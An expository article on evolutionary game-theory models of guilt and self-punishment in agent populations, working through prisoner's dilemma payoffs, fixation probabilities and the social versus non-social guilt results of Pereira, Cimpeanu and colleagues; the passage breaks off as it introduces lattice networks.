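# Evolutionary game models of guilt and self-punishment in populations of artificial agents

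## Repeated dilemmas, imitation of success, and what counts as guilt in a model

Evolutionary game models of guilt use mathematics or computer simulation to study populations in which some agents penalise themselves after cheating a partner. Researchers build them to find out when such agents survive among others that cheat without penalising themselves. The models use evolutionary game theory, which began in biology in the 1970s. A modeller describes a social encounter as a game, gives every agent a strategy for playing it, and lets strategies with higher payoffs spread at the expense of those with lower payoffs. Philosophers of science have applied this method to guilt to learn how a human emotion could have evolved, while computer scientists want groups of software agents that cooperate without a supervisor. In both fields, "guilt" means a rule of behaviour that carries a penalty, and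 the modellers do not claim that their agents feel anything.

It is hard to see why guilt evolved. Fear helps animals avoid predators, but guilt leads people to give things up when no one is watching, accept punishment readily and sometimes punish themselves. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, credit the philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey with pressing this puzzle. Even if guilt helps the group, members without it would benefit from the same cooperation without making these sacrifices, so they should multiply. Most modellers therefore look for ways that guilt benefits the individual who feels it.

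The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that guilt provides such a benefit by making cheating less attractive. A cheat may gain materially but also suffers, and people cooperate to avoid that suffering. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), and observed that people refrain from cheating even partners they are unlikely to meet again. Both men thought guilt evolved biologically. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, thought it equally possible that guilt arose under cultural pressure, and complained that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis with an in-depth model.

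### The dilemma and its numbers

In nearly all of this work, agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R; if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

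A simpler version, the donation game, needs only two numbers. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the values used here unless stated otherwise, an agent earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = b − c = 1 | S = −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | T = b = 2 | P = 0 |

The donation game is convenient because defecting always gains an agent exactly c, here one unit, compared with cooperating against the same partner. In the general prisoner's dilemma, the gain depends on what the partner does, and the conditions for guilt to spread contain the average gain, (T − R + P − S)/2. In the donation game, this average is just c.

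Guilt can do little in a single round, since an agent that repents has no later round in which to behave better. The same two agents therefore play Ω rounds in a row, here ten. Modellers of the repeated game also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game always meets this condition. Over ten rounds, two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets an unconditional cooperator earns 20, and the cooperator loses 10. Pereira and colleagues divide these totals by Ω to get the average payoff per round. A deduction for guilt made once in the match therefore lowers an agent's average a tenth as much as the same deduction made every round.

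Rosenstock and O’Connor use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the table above with one added to every entry, so the temptation is the same. The number of rounds varies in their game, because the match continues after each round with probability n. This gives 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, or 20 when n is 0.95.

When a dilemma is repeated, cooperation can succeed through reciprocity, even without guilt. The best-known reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 10 over ten rounds. Against a defector, it loses 1 in the first round, and the defector gains nothing after that.

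### Copying those who earn more

Payoffs alone do not change a population. Pereira and colleagues, and later Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, let agents copy one another. An agent A compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another agent B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}}$$

This is the Fermi rule. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 an agent copies the other with probability 0.5 whatever their payoffs, and as β grows agents become nearly certain to copy a better earner. Both papers use β = 1 for their main results. At that value an agent copies someone who earns one unit more with probability 0.73 and someone who earns one unit less with probability 0.27. Bad strategies therefore spread by chance quite often, which can noticeably affect a population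 of a hundred.

Both papers start from a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so an agent's average payoff depends on how many agents play each strategy. Suppose k of N agents play strategy A and the rest play B, and write π(A,B) for what an A player earns against a B player. An A player has N − 1 possible partners, of whom k − 1 play A and N − k play B. Its average payoff, Π_A(k), is the mean of π(A,A) and π(A,B) weighted by those counts. A B player's average payoff, Π_B(k), is calculated the same way from its partners, of whom k play A and N − k − 1 play B.

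Copying can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so the modellers add rare mutations: now and then an agent switches to a random strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's descendants either take over the whole population or vanish before the next mutant appears. At most two strategies are ever in play at once, and the dynamics come down to one quantity for each pair, the chance ρ that a single A mutant takes over a population of B players. With the Fermi rule it works out as

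$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \exp\left(-\beta \sum_{j=1}^{i} [\Pi_A(j) - \Pi_B(j)]\right)}$$

If the two strategies always earn the same, every term in the sum is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection favors a mutant whose ρ is greater than 1/N, which is 1 in 100 when N = 100.

With the payoffs above and β = 1, a single unconditional defector among 99 unconditional cooperators has a ρ of about 0.64, because defectors earn about one unit more per round at every stage of the takeover. A lone cooperator among defectors has a negligible chance of taking over. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors starts slightly behind, because everyone it meets exploits it once. Tit-for-tat earns more than defection only once 13 agents play it, and it can reach that number only by chance. Even so, its ρ is about 0.023, more than twice the neutral value.

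From these chances the modellers calculate the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over the very long run. With only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors in the mix, the population is all tit-for-tat about 69% of the time, all defectors a little under 30%, and all cooperators about 1%. Defectors can take over because tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically towards each other, so the population can drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, which defectors then exploit and replace. The whole population is playing a single strategy at nearly every moment, so when Pereira and colleagues report that a strategy has a frequency of 70% in a well-mixed population, they mean that the population spends 70% of the time playing it.

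A quicker test exists for comparing two strategies. In a large population an A mutant is more likely to take over B players than the reverse if

$$\pi(A,A) + \pi(A,B) > \pi(B,A) + \pi(B,B)$$

A is then risk-dominant over B, meaning that A earns more than B on average against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Unconditional cooperation is not risk-dominant over defection, because its payoffs sum to 1 − 1 = 0 and defection's sum to 2 + 0 = 2. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over defection in a ten-round game, where its payoffs sum to 10 − 1 = 9 and defection's still sum to 2. The same is true for any number of rounds above three.

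Most of the formulas in the guilt literature come from this inequality because it gives short conditions. But it compares only two strategies at a time. A strategy can beat defection in a direct contest and still lose the population to it for long periods, because unconditional cooperators can replace that strategy and defectors can then replace them. A risk-dominance result is therefore weak evidence of how common guilt would be unless it is reported with the share of time the population spends in each strategy.

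O'Connor and Rosenstock mostly use another rule, the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The rule has no randomness, so a natural check is whether a few newcomers with a different strategy could invade an established population.

### How guilt gets into the game

A game of this kind consists of players, strategies and payoffs, so it does not represent emotions directly. Rosenstock and O'Connor reason that if selection favours a behaviour in a given environment, and an emotion causes that behaviour in humans, then the emotion should be selected for there too. The modeller therefore only has to represent the behaviour that guilt causes.

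O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, sorts guilt-related behaviour in humans by when it happens. Before an act, people hold back because they expect to feel guilty. Afterwards, guilt leads them to apologise, give gifts, punish themselves and accept punishment from others. Other people tend to punish less when they see remorse.

An agent in the donation game gains c by defecting. If it anticipates guilt that would reduce its payoff by more than c, it cooperates. It never incurs that guilt, because it never defects, but it forgoes c. An agent deterred every time plays exactly like an unconditional cooperator, and defectors easily take over a population of unconditional cooperators. Guilt-prone agents therefore also need partners who reciprocate, a group that punishes defection, or, in Frank's account, some way for others to recognise them and choose them as partners.

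Guilt after the act does affect payoffs. Pereira and colleagues model it with a counter and two fixed numbers, an approach taken from Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam's 2009 design for military robots. Each agent has a guilt level g, which starts at zero and rises by one after every act the agent counts as wrong. The guilt threshold G is the number of its own wrongs the agent tolerates. Once g exceeds G, the agent must relieve its guilt, and each time it does so it loses a payoff γ, the guilt cost, and g falls by one. An agent with G = 0 therefore loses γ after its first defection. An agent with infinite G, termed unemotional in the papers, never loses any payoff to guilt. In a ten-round match, any threshold of ten or more has the same effect as an infinite one.

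Self-punishment does not always improve an agent's behavior. An adaptive guilt-prone agent punishes itself and then cooperates for the rest of the match, while a non-adaptive one keeps defecting and punishes itself again every round. In a ten-round match against an unconditional cooperator, with G = 0 and γ = 1.1 (one of the values Pereira and colleagues use), the adaptive agent earns 2 in the first round, loses 1.1 to guilt, and earns 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 9.9. The non-adaptive agent earns 2 and loses 1.1 in every round, for a total of 9. The unemotional defector earns 20.

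On those figures, guilt is a handicap against a cooperator, but two adaptive agents do better together than two unemotional defectors. The adaptive agents both defect in the first round and earn nothing, each lose 1.1, and then cooperate nine times, ending on 7.9 each, where the unemotional defectors would end on zero. Whether guilt-prone agents can survive depends on how often they earn that 7.9 and how they fare against defectors.

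Models also differ in what happens to the penalty. Pereira and colleagues treat γ as a pure loss, representing self-punishment or a sincere apology that does the victim no material good. Other modellers have the wrongdoer compensate the victim, which also changes the victim's payoff and gives the victim a reason to accept. The first version is the harder test of whether guilt can evolve, because nobody gains directly from the penance.

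### What the set-up leaves out

O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, acknowledges that models like these concern behaviour, not psychology. Anything that made an agent take a loss and reform would work as well in them as guilt does, so the link to the human emotion has to come from evidence about people. The models also don't explain how a population comes to regard an act as wrong. In the basic version, the modeller defines defection as wrong for every guilt-prone agent, whereas human cultures differ considerably over what people should feel guilty about. The copying rule leaves open whether guilt spreads by inheritance or by learning. Pereira and colleagues describe the threshold as part of an agent's genotype but let strategies spread by imitation. The distinction matters for claims about human history, though hardly for software agents.

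The models of Pereira and colleagues and of Cimpeanu and colleagues have two further omissions that affect the results themselves. First, their agents never defect by accident. A guilt-prone agent that always means to cooperate therefore has nothing to repent and is indistinguishable from an unemotional cooperator, so Cimpeanu and colleagues drop it from their list. Yet guilt seems most useful to an agent that normally cooperates but sometimes defects by mistake, and Rosenstock and O'Connor build their model around this case. Second, neither model includes tit-for-tat, which does well against defectors at these payoffs without losing anything to guilt. The guilt-prone agents that succeed in these models have beaten unconditional defectors and various agents that repent half-heartedly, but they have not had to compete with an unemotional agent that simply reciprocates.

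## Private guilt and guilt that depends on the partner

Pereira and colleagues built two versions of their model, which differ only in what makes an agent feel guilty. In the private version, which later papers call non-social guilt, an agent's guilt level g rises every time it defects, whatever its partner did. In the social version, defecting raises g only if the partner cooperated or showed guilt about defecting. Private guilt never becomes common, while social guilt can spread to most of the population, but only in a narrow range of conditions, and it isn't obvious that guilt is the reason it spreads.

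Five strategies compete in both versions. The label of each guilt-prone strategy gives its move before and after guilt, so DGC means "defect, feel guilty, cooperate".

| Strategy | Label | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | C | Cooperates in every round and never feels guilt |
| Unemotional defector | D | Defects in every round and never feels guilt |
| Guilt-prone cooperator | CGC | Cooperates in every round, so has nothing to repent |
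| Non-adaptive agent | DGD | Defects in every round and pays γ whenever it feels guilty |
| Adaptive agent | DGC | Defects, pays γ when it feels guilty, then cooperates for the rest of the match |

All the guilt-prone agents have a guilt threshold of zero. Pereira and colleagues keep the guilt-prone cooperator for completeness, although it behaves the same as the unconditional cooperator and including it affects their results. The adaptive agent deliberately defects at the start of every match, even against a partner that always cooperates.

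### Why private guilt fails

The next table gives average payoffs per round in the private version, for a ten-round match with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1. Each entry is what the agent in that row earns against the partner in that column. The table omits the guilt-prone cooperator because its row and column would be the same as the first ones.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unemotional defector | Non-adaptive agent | Adaptive agent |
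|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Unemotional defector | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Non-adaptive agent | 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive agent | 0.99 | −1.01 | −1.01 | 0.79 |

The unemotional defector earns the most in every column, and it beats the adaptive agent by the same 1.01 each time. The gap is constant because no agent in this version reacts to its partner. A given partner therefore hands out the same help to everyone it meets, and two agents facing it can differ only in what they give away. The adaptive agent pays c in each of the last Ω − 1 rounds and pays γ once, while the defector pays nothing. Averaged over the match, the defector's lead is

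$$\frac{\gamma + (\Omega - 1)c}{\Omega}$$

Even if guilt carried no direct penalty (γ = 0), the lead would still be 0.9, because most of the loss comes from the cooperation that follows guilt. Longer matches don't help, since the lead then approaches c. A larger b doesn't help either, because b isn't in the formula. Pereira and colleagues tried γ = 0.5, 1.1 and 10, and at each value the population consisted of unemotional defectors essentially all the time.

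They take this as support for the common-sense view that feeling guilty about harming someone makes sense only if that person isn't trying to harm you. They use war as an example.

### Making guilt depend on the partner

In the social version, an adaptive agent that meets an unemotional defector sees no remorse, feels none itself and goes on defecting. This changes three payoffs in the table to 0. The unemotional defector's payoff against an adaptive agent falls from 1.8, while the adaptive agent's payoff against the defector rises from −1.01 and the non-adaptive agent's rises from −1.1.

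The test for risk-dominance now gives adaptive agents a chance. Against its own kind, an adaptive agent earns nothing in the first round, loses γ, and then earns b − c in each remaining round. Against an unemotional defector it earns 0. The defector earns 0 from both kinds of partner, so the adaptive agent is risk-dominant over it when

$$\gamma < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

In words, relieving guilt must cost less than the cooperation that it leads to is worth.

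Non-adaptive agents do show guilt, so adaptive agents cooperate with them. Both kinds defect in the first round against a guilt-prone partner and lose γ to guilt. In every later round, the adaptive agent cooperates and loses c, while the non-adaptive agent defects and loses γ again. The adaptive agent therefore does better by (Ω − 1)(γ − c)/Ω, which is positive only when γ is larger than c. When γ is smaller than c, the non-adaptive agent does better by continuing to defect and feel guilty.

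Putting the two conditions together gives the paper's main formula:

$$c < \gamma < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

With the standard numbers γ must lie between 1 and 9. Pereira and colleagues calculated how much of the time the population spends in each state for one value inside that window and one on either side of it:

| Guilt cost γ | Average payoff when two adaptive agents meet | Adaptive | Non-adaptive | Unemotional defectors | Cooperators of both kinds |
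|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 15% | 14% | 72% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.79 | 67% | 0% | 30% | 2% each |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At γ = 10, two adaptive agents that reform each lose 10 and gain only 9 from nine rounds of cooperation, so they end up worse off than two defectors.

At γ = 0.5 the population cycles among three strategies. Adaptive agents replace unemotional defectors because they earn 0.85 from each other and lose nothing to a defector. Non-adaptive agents then spread because they earn 1.3 a round from an adaptive partner that keeps forgiving them. But non-adaptive agents earn −0.5 from each other, so unemotional defectors soon replace them. The defectors stay longest because adaptive agents need many attempts to replace them.

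With the payoffs Pereira and colleagues use, unemotional defectors dominate the population most of the time at γ = 0.5, and non-adaptive agents overtake them only when γ is close to zero. Pereira and colleagues describe non-adaptive agents as dominant when γ is too small, which is accurate for the contest between non-adaptive and adaptive agents.

At γ = 1.1, adaptive agents resist both kinds of defector. An adaptive agent earns 0.79 per round with another adaptive agent and 0 with an unemotional defector, while a non-adaptive agent earns only 0.7 with an adaptive one. Adaptive agents cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten, so cooperation across the population, including the few unconditional cooperators, averages about 64%, compared with zero under private guilt.

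### Why the useful range is so narrow

Adaptive agents beat both kinds of defector in a direct contest when γ is between 1 and 9. But Pereira and colleagues report that adaptive agents are the most common strategy only when γ is between roughly 1.0 and 1.5. With the same payoffs and γ = 5, adaptive agents dominate the population about 6% of the time and unemotional defectors about 87%.

The formula leaves out unconditional cooperators. Compare one with an adaptive agent when both have a cooperative partner of either kind. The adaptive agent saves c by cheating in the first round, pays γ for it, and then behaves identically, so the unconditional cooperator is ahead by

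$$\frac{\gamma - c}{\Omega}$$

This is positive exactly when γ exceeds c. An adaptive agent needs γ > c to beat non-adaptive agents and γ < c to beat unconditional cooperators, so no guilt cost lets it beat both. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an early draft of their later paper, points out this reversal. Because of it, the population can return to defection by way of unconditional cooperators, as tit-for-tat populations do.

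How often this happens depends on the size of the cooperators' advantage. At γ = 1.1 their advantage is only 0.01 a round, and a single unconditional cooperator takes over a population of adaptive agents with a probability of about 0.014, barely above the neutral 0.01. Defectors then replace the cooperators easily, and an adaptive agent takes the population back with a probability of only about 0.067 per attempt. At γ = 1.5 the cooperators' advantage is 0.05 and their chance of taking over is about 0.047, more than three times as high. Adaptive agents take the population back from defectors no faster than at γ = 1.1, so defectors become more common than adaptive agents. With these payoffs, the two are equally common at a γ of about 1.35, a little below the 1.5 in the paper.

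Counting the two kinds of cooperator as separate strategies doubles the rate at which mutation produces an agent that can undo guilt. Counting them as one strategy raises the adaptive agents' share at γ = 1.1 from 67% to about 80%. Neither figure is more natural, because the model assumes that all mutations are equally likely. The 67% is not an estimate of how common guilt would be anywhere.

For b/c = 4, Pereira and colleagues report a much wider range of γ, from 1.0 to 5.0. A larger benefit helps adaptive agents because they earn more from one another and recover the population from defectors more quickly. But the cooperators' advantage, (γ − c)/Ω, doesn't depend on b. At γ = 5 it is 0.4 a round, and an unconditional cooperator takes over adaptive agents about a third of the time, while an adaptive agent takes over defectors only about a tenth of the time. With the paper's payoffs and stated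 settings, adaptive agents would hold the population around 12% of the time at γ = 5. They would stop being the most common strategy when γ passed about 1.7, which is hard to reconcile with the reported upper limit of 5.0.

### Longer games and higher thresholds

Pereira and colleagues tried matches of 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and found that adaptive agents are more common in longer matches, and over a wider range of γ. Their explanation is that an agent loses γ once and then benefits from a longer relationship. Longer matches also shrink the cooperators' advantage. In a ten-round match, an adaptive agent loses 0.01 a round at γ = 1.1, but with 100 rounds it doesn't lose that much until γ reaches 2.

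The most favourable γ stays slightly above c in all of these runs. It rises a little with the number of rounds, but hardly depends on the benefit once b/c is at least about 1.5. Pereira and colleagues do not explain why. A likely reason is that this γ must balance the adaptive agent's lead over non-adaptive agents against its deficit to unconditional cooperators, and both depend on γ − c and the number of rounds but not on b.

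They also tried agents that tolerate some wrongs in themselves. An adaptive agent with guilt threshold G cheats G + 1 times, pays γ once and then cooperates. It loses G rounds of cooperation with its own kind, so the condition for beating defectors becomes

$$c < \gamma < (\Omega - G - 1)(b - c)$$

In the ten-round game, the upper limit falls from 9 at G = 0 to 2 at G = 7, and at G = 8 no value qualifies. Adaptive agents reach high frequencies over a wide range of intermediate values of the threshold G, and unemotional defectors win only when G is too large.

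The contest with unconditional cooperators explains this. At G = 1, an adaptive agent cheats a cooperator twice but loses γ only once. When γ = 1.1, it earns 4 in the first two rounds, loses 1.1 and earns 8 in the other eight, an average of 1.09 per round. An unconditional cooperator paired with another earns only 1. In general, the adaptive agent beats the unconditional cooperator whenever γ is less than (G + 1)c. The population then no longer returns to defection through unconditional cooperators, and on these payoffs it consists of adaptive agents more than 99% of the time. Cooperation rises to about 80%, the maximum for agents who cheat in two rounds out of ten.

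So guilt-prone agents do best in this model when their guilt is somewhat lax, because they can then exploit the agents that never cheat anyone. A high share of guilt-prone agents is also a poor indicator of how much cooperation there is. At G = 5 and γ = 1.1, adaptive agents still dominate the population most of the time, but a pair of them cooperates only in the last four rounds. Pereira and colleagues find that cooperation peaks at the smallest threshold that brings adaptive agents close to their highest frequency. They give every guilt-prone agent in a run the same threshold and leave mixed thresholds to future work.

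### Guilt or a costly password?

The adaptive agent in the social version cooperates conditionally, as tit-for-tat does. It cooperates with partners that cooperate or show guilt, and defects against everyone else. Rosenstock and O'Connor hold that guilt benefits the individual where partners reciprocate or punish, and in the social version the adaptive agents themselves reciprocate. This conditionality may be what sustains cooperation. If so, γ is a loss of payoff by which two agents identify themselves to each other before they start to cooperate.

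We can test the guilt cost, γ, and the conditionality by removing each in turn. Without the conditionality, guilt is private and fails whatever the value of γ. If guilt stays conditional but γ is zero, adaptive agents still beat unemotional defectors, and by more than before, because two adaptive agents now earn 0.9 a round. But non-adaptive agents beat the adaptive ones, because they can now defect and show guilt without a penalty.

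The penalty therefore matters, but only because the adaptive agent checks whether its partner shows remorse and ignores whether the partner cooperates. If a partner defects in all ten rounds, the agent will still cooperate in the last nine as long as the partner keeps incurring γ. Only this penalty makes the strategy unprofitable for the partner. If the adaptive agent stopped cooperating after a second defection, the penalty wouldn't need to exceed c, because the partner could no longer exploit the agent.

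Tit-for-tat, which is missing from the competing strategies, responds only to its partner's conduct. Suppose it plays ten rounds with an adaptive agent at γ = 1.1. In round one, tit-for-tat cooperates and the adaptive agent defects, loses γ from its payoff, and switches to cooperating. In round two, tit-for-tat retaliates. If the adaptive agent keeps cooperating anyway, as it does with a non-adaptive partner, both cooperate for the remaining eight rounds. Tit-for-tat ends with 9 and the adaptive agent with 7.9. Two tit-for-tat players get 10 each, and two adaptive agents get 7.9 each. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than the adaptive strategy against either partner, and a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of adaptive agents with a probability of about 0.11, eleven times the neutral value.

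Adding tit-for-tat to the five original strategies reduces the adaptive agents' share of the time from 67% to about 9% in the same calculation. Tit-for-tat gets about 70% and unemotional defectors about 18%. This is a rough test, since it rests on that assumption about round two and on a single set of payoffs, but it suggests that the success of guilt depends heavily on which competing strategies the model includes.

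However, an adaptive agent never cooperates with an unemotional defector, whereas tit-for-tat loses one round to it. Adaptive agents are therefore more likely to invade a population of defectors, with a probability of 0.067 compared with 0.023 for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also benefits from the model's assumption that players never make mistakes. If players could defect by accident, two tit-for-tat players would fall into rounds of mutual retaliation, and an agent that can show it is sorry might do better.

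The social version also does not address a timing problem. When two adaptive agents meet, both defect in the first round, and neither should feel guilty unless the other does. If each waited to see the other incur the guilt cost γ, neither ever would, and both would keep defecting like unemotional agents. The payoffs are calculated as if both feel guilty at once, so each must be able to recognise the other's guilt before γ has changed the partner's behaviour. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues suggest in a companion paper, *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, that signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact could reveal guilt. People may well give such signs, but software agents would need a designed equivalent. Agents in this model also read the signs without error and with no loss of payoff; later work adds a social cost, γs, for reading them.

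No agent in the model can fake remorse. The non-adaptive agent comes closest, but it takes the full guilt penalty γ every time. An agent that showed remorse without taking the penalty would earn 1.8 a round from an adaptive partner, the same as the unemotional defector earns under private guilt.

### The case for modelling guilt explicitly

If conditional cooperation can do so much, a modeller needs a reason to give agents a guilt level. Agents in earlier evolutionary models could apologise and forgive without a guilt variable. In models that Pereira and colleagues' own group had worked on, players made an agreement, and whoever broke it could apologise by compensating the other. Pereira and colleagues argue that an explicit counter and threshold let a modeller study things these models couldn't represent, such as how wrongs add up, or how an agent might anticipate its own guilt when deciding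 what to do. They also wanted to know when it is worth building emotions into software agents.

The results for higher thresholds are the best evidence for this argument, since they would be awkward to produce without a count of wrongs. The model's agents don't anticipate regret, though, so it never keeps them from defecting a first time.

The model also deliberately leaves out compensation, and social guilt spreads even though the wronged party receives no payment. The companion paper draws a similar contrast with Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, noting that the experience of guilt does not directly reduce payoffs there. It also distinguishes the model from one by Benoit Gaudou, Emiliano Lorini and Eunate Mayor, in which each agent has a dislike of guilt built into its preferences and learns individually from its past encounters. Agents in that model don't punish themselves, and strategies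 don't spread by imitation.

The password reading has a precedent in the group's own earlier work. *Guilt for Non-Humans*, by Pereira, Han and colleagues, treats the pain of guilt both as an internal punishment and as a signal that others can trust because it is costly. The second idea comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that a signal can be honest because it is too costly for a pretender to send. The group then planned to add guilt to an existing model of apology, revenge and forgiveness by splitting each defecting strategy into a guilty and a guiltless kind. They predicted that guilty agents would recover the payoff they lost to guilt through costlier apologies from others and a better chance of forgiveness. The model they eventually published has no such compensation, and guilty agents recover their losses only through later rounds of cooperation.

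In the published model, γ acts as both a punishment and a signal. Against non-adaptive agents it works as a punishment, because it removes the gain from cheating again. Against unemotional defectors it works as a signal, because they never incur it and so never receive cooperation. Calling γ an "entry fee" instead of "guilt" would not change any payoff. The name matters more for a claim about human emotion, where "guilt" is fair only if human guilt also switches off so readily when the other person shows no remorse.

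### Other models of self-punishment

Most evolutionary work on punishment concerns agents that punish others. Much of it uses the public goods game, in which group members can contribute to a common pool and everyone shares the proceeds, including those who contributed nothing. In *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), for example, players occupy fixed positions in a structured population, and some give up part of their payoff to punish defectors. The punishers are cooperators in one variant of the model and defectors in another, but in both they punish only other players. Punishment promotes cooperation in both variants, though by completely different mechanisms.

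Extending social guilt to groups would require further modelling decisions. In a two-player match, an agent's guilt depends on its only partner. A defector in a group of five might have two partners who cooperated, one who defected and showed remorse, and one who defected and showed none. A modeller would have to decide whether one partner who cooperated or showed remorse is enough to trigger guilt, or whether most partners must have done so. If one were enough, guilt-prone agents would punish themselves and reform even in groups made up mostly of remorseless defectors, much as they do under private guilt.

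Self-imposed losses appear in work on indirect reciprocity, where people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. An onlooker who sees only the refusal may take it for selfishness. In one model, a player who has refused help can give up some resources to clear its name. Onlookers then need to know only what a player did, not whether its partner deserved it, and the strategy withstands both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In two experiments, people used this option without prompting and took its use by others as a sign of cooperative intent. Like γ, the loss benefits nobody else. But the motive is almost the reverse of guilt, since the player believes the refusal was justified and accepts the loss to convince others of this.

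## Guilt-prone agents on networks

Every result so far assumes that any agent can meet any other. But people and many software agents mostly deal with a few regular partners, so a defector can exploit only its neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues asked whether private guilt, which fails completely in a well-mixed population, could succeed under this limit. They also dropped the assumption that an agent can read its partner's remorse without losing any payoff.

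### Six strategies and a price for reading partners

In the new model, an agent with social guilt pays a social cost, γs, for reading its partner's guilt or signalling its own. An agent with non-social (private) guilt avoids this cost. Both kinds compete in the same population:

| Strategy | Label | Behaviour | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | C | Always cooperates | Nothing for guilt |
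| Unemotional defector | D | Always defects | Nothing |
| Non-social, non-adaptive | DGDN | Always defects | γ every round |
| Non-social, adaptive | DGCN | Defects once, then cooperates with anyone | γ once |
| Social, non-adaptive | DGDS | Always defects | γs every round, plus γ unless the partner is an unemotional defector |
| Social, adaptive | DGCS | Defects once, then cooperates unless the partner is an unemotional defector | γ and γs once, or γs every round against an unemotional defector |

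The last entry has a large effect. The payoffs in *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the study, imply that a social adaptive agent stops checking once it has seen remorse. Against an unemotional defector it never sees any, so it loses γs in all ten rounds and gets nothing in return.

The risk-dominance test then gives the condition for social adaptive agents to beat unemotional defectors:

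$$\gamma + (\Omega + 1)\gamma_s < (\Omega - 1)(b - c)$$

The left side is the agent's total cost over two matches, γ + γs against its own kind and Ωγs against a defector. The right side is the value of the cooperation it gets from its own kind. With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the condition becomes γ + 11γs < 9. If reading a partner has no cost, γ can be anything below 9, as before. A social cost of 0.1 lowers this limit to 7.9, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 3.5. At γs = 1, the cost of reading partners alone is 11, so no guilt cost satisfies the condition.

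Cimpeanu and colleagues put the highest workable social cost, γs, at (Ω − 1)(b − c)/(Ω + 1), which is about 0.82 here. The true limit is a little lower, because the guilt cost γ must also be high enough to keep non-adaptive agents out. Keeping out the non-social kind requires γ > c + γs/(Ω − 1), and the two conditions cannot both be met once γs reaches 0.72.

Longer matches barely help, because every extra round with a defector means another check. The ceiling on γs only approaches b − c as rounds are added. An agent that stopped after one check would need only γ + 2γs < 9, which allows a social cost of 1 with any γ below 7. The model's unfavorable result for checking at high γs therefore depends heavily on how often agents check.

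### How cheap guilt undermines social guilt

In a population made up entirely of social adaptive agents, everyone repents, so checking gains nothing. A non-social adaptive agent behaves the same way there but avoids losing γs once per match, so it earns γs/Ω more per round. Non-social guilt can therefore replace social guilt, but then nobody checks, and an unemotional defector can exploit everyone. Once defectors have taken over, social adaptive agents can return because they refuse to cooperate with them. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this as a cycle from social guilt to non-social guilt to defection and back.

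At γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, non-social agents earn only 0.01 more per round than social agents, and a single one takes over a social population with a probability of about 0.016. For an unconditional cooperator, the probability is about 0.056, because its advantage per round is (γ + γs − c)/Ω = 0.06. The cooperator's advantage is larger than the non-social agent's whenever γ exceeds c, a condition that social guilt requires anyway. The population therefore still usually passes through unconditional cooperation before returning to defection.

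Cimpeanu and colleagues calculated how much time a well-mixed population of 100 spends in each state, with b = 2 and c = 1:

| γ | γs | Social adaptive | Non-social adaptive | Non-adaptive, both kinds | Unemotional defectors | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3% | 0% | 45% | 52% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 20% | 77% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 51% | 1% | 0% | 44% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 24% | 1% | 0% | 73% | 2% |
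| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A social cost of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of cooperating once, halves the share of social guilt. Non-social guilt never exceeds 1%.

In the last row of the table, where γs = 0.5, the condition allows any γ below 3.5, so γ = 1.5 satisfies it, yet defectors dominate the population all the time. This is possible because the formula shows only that social guilt is more likely to replace defection than the reverse, and both can be almost impossible. A lone social agent among defectors loses 0.5 per round to checking, and social agents earn more than defectors only once there are 43 of them. The chance that a lone social agent's strategy takes over the population is about one in a million. At γs = 0.1, the threshold is 13, the same as for tit-for-tat, and the strategy takes over about 2% of the time.

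### Lattices and scale-free networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues then put the six strategies on two kinds of network. The first is a square lattice of 30 × 30 agents, each with four neighbours. The edges wrap around, so every position is equivalent.

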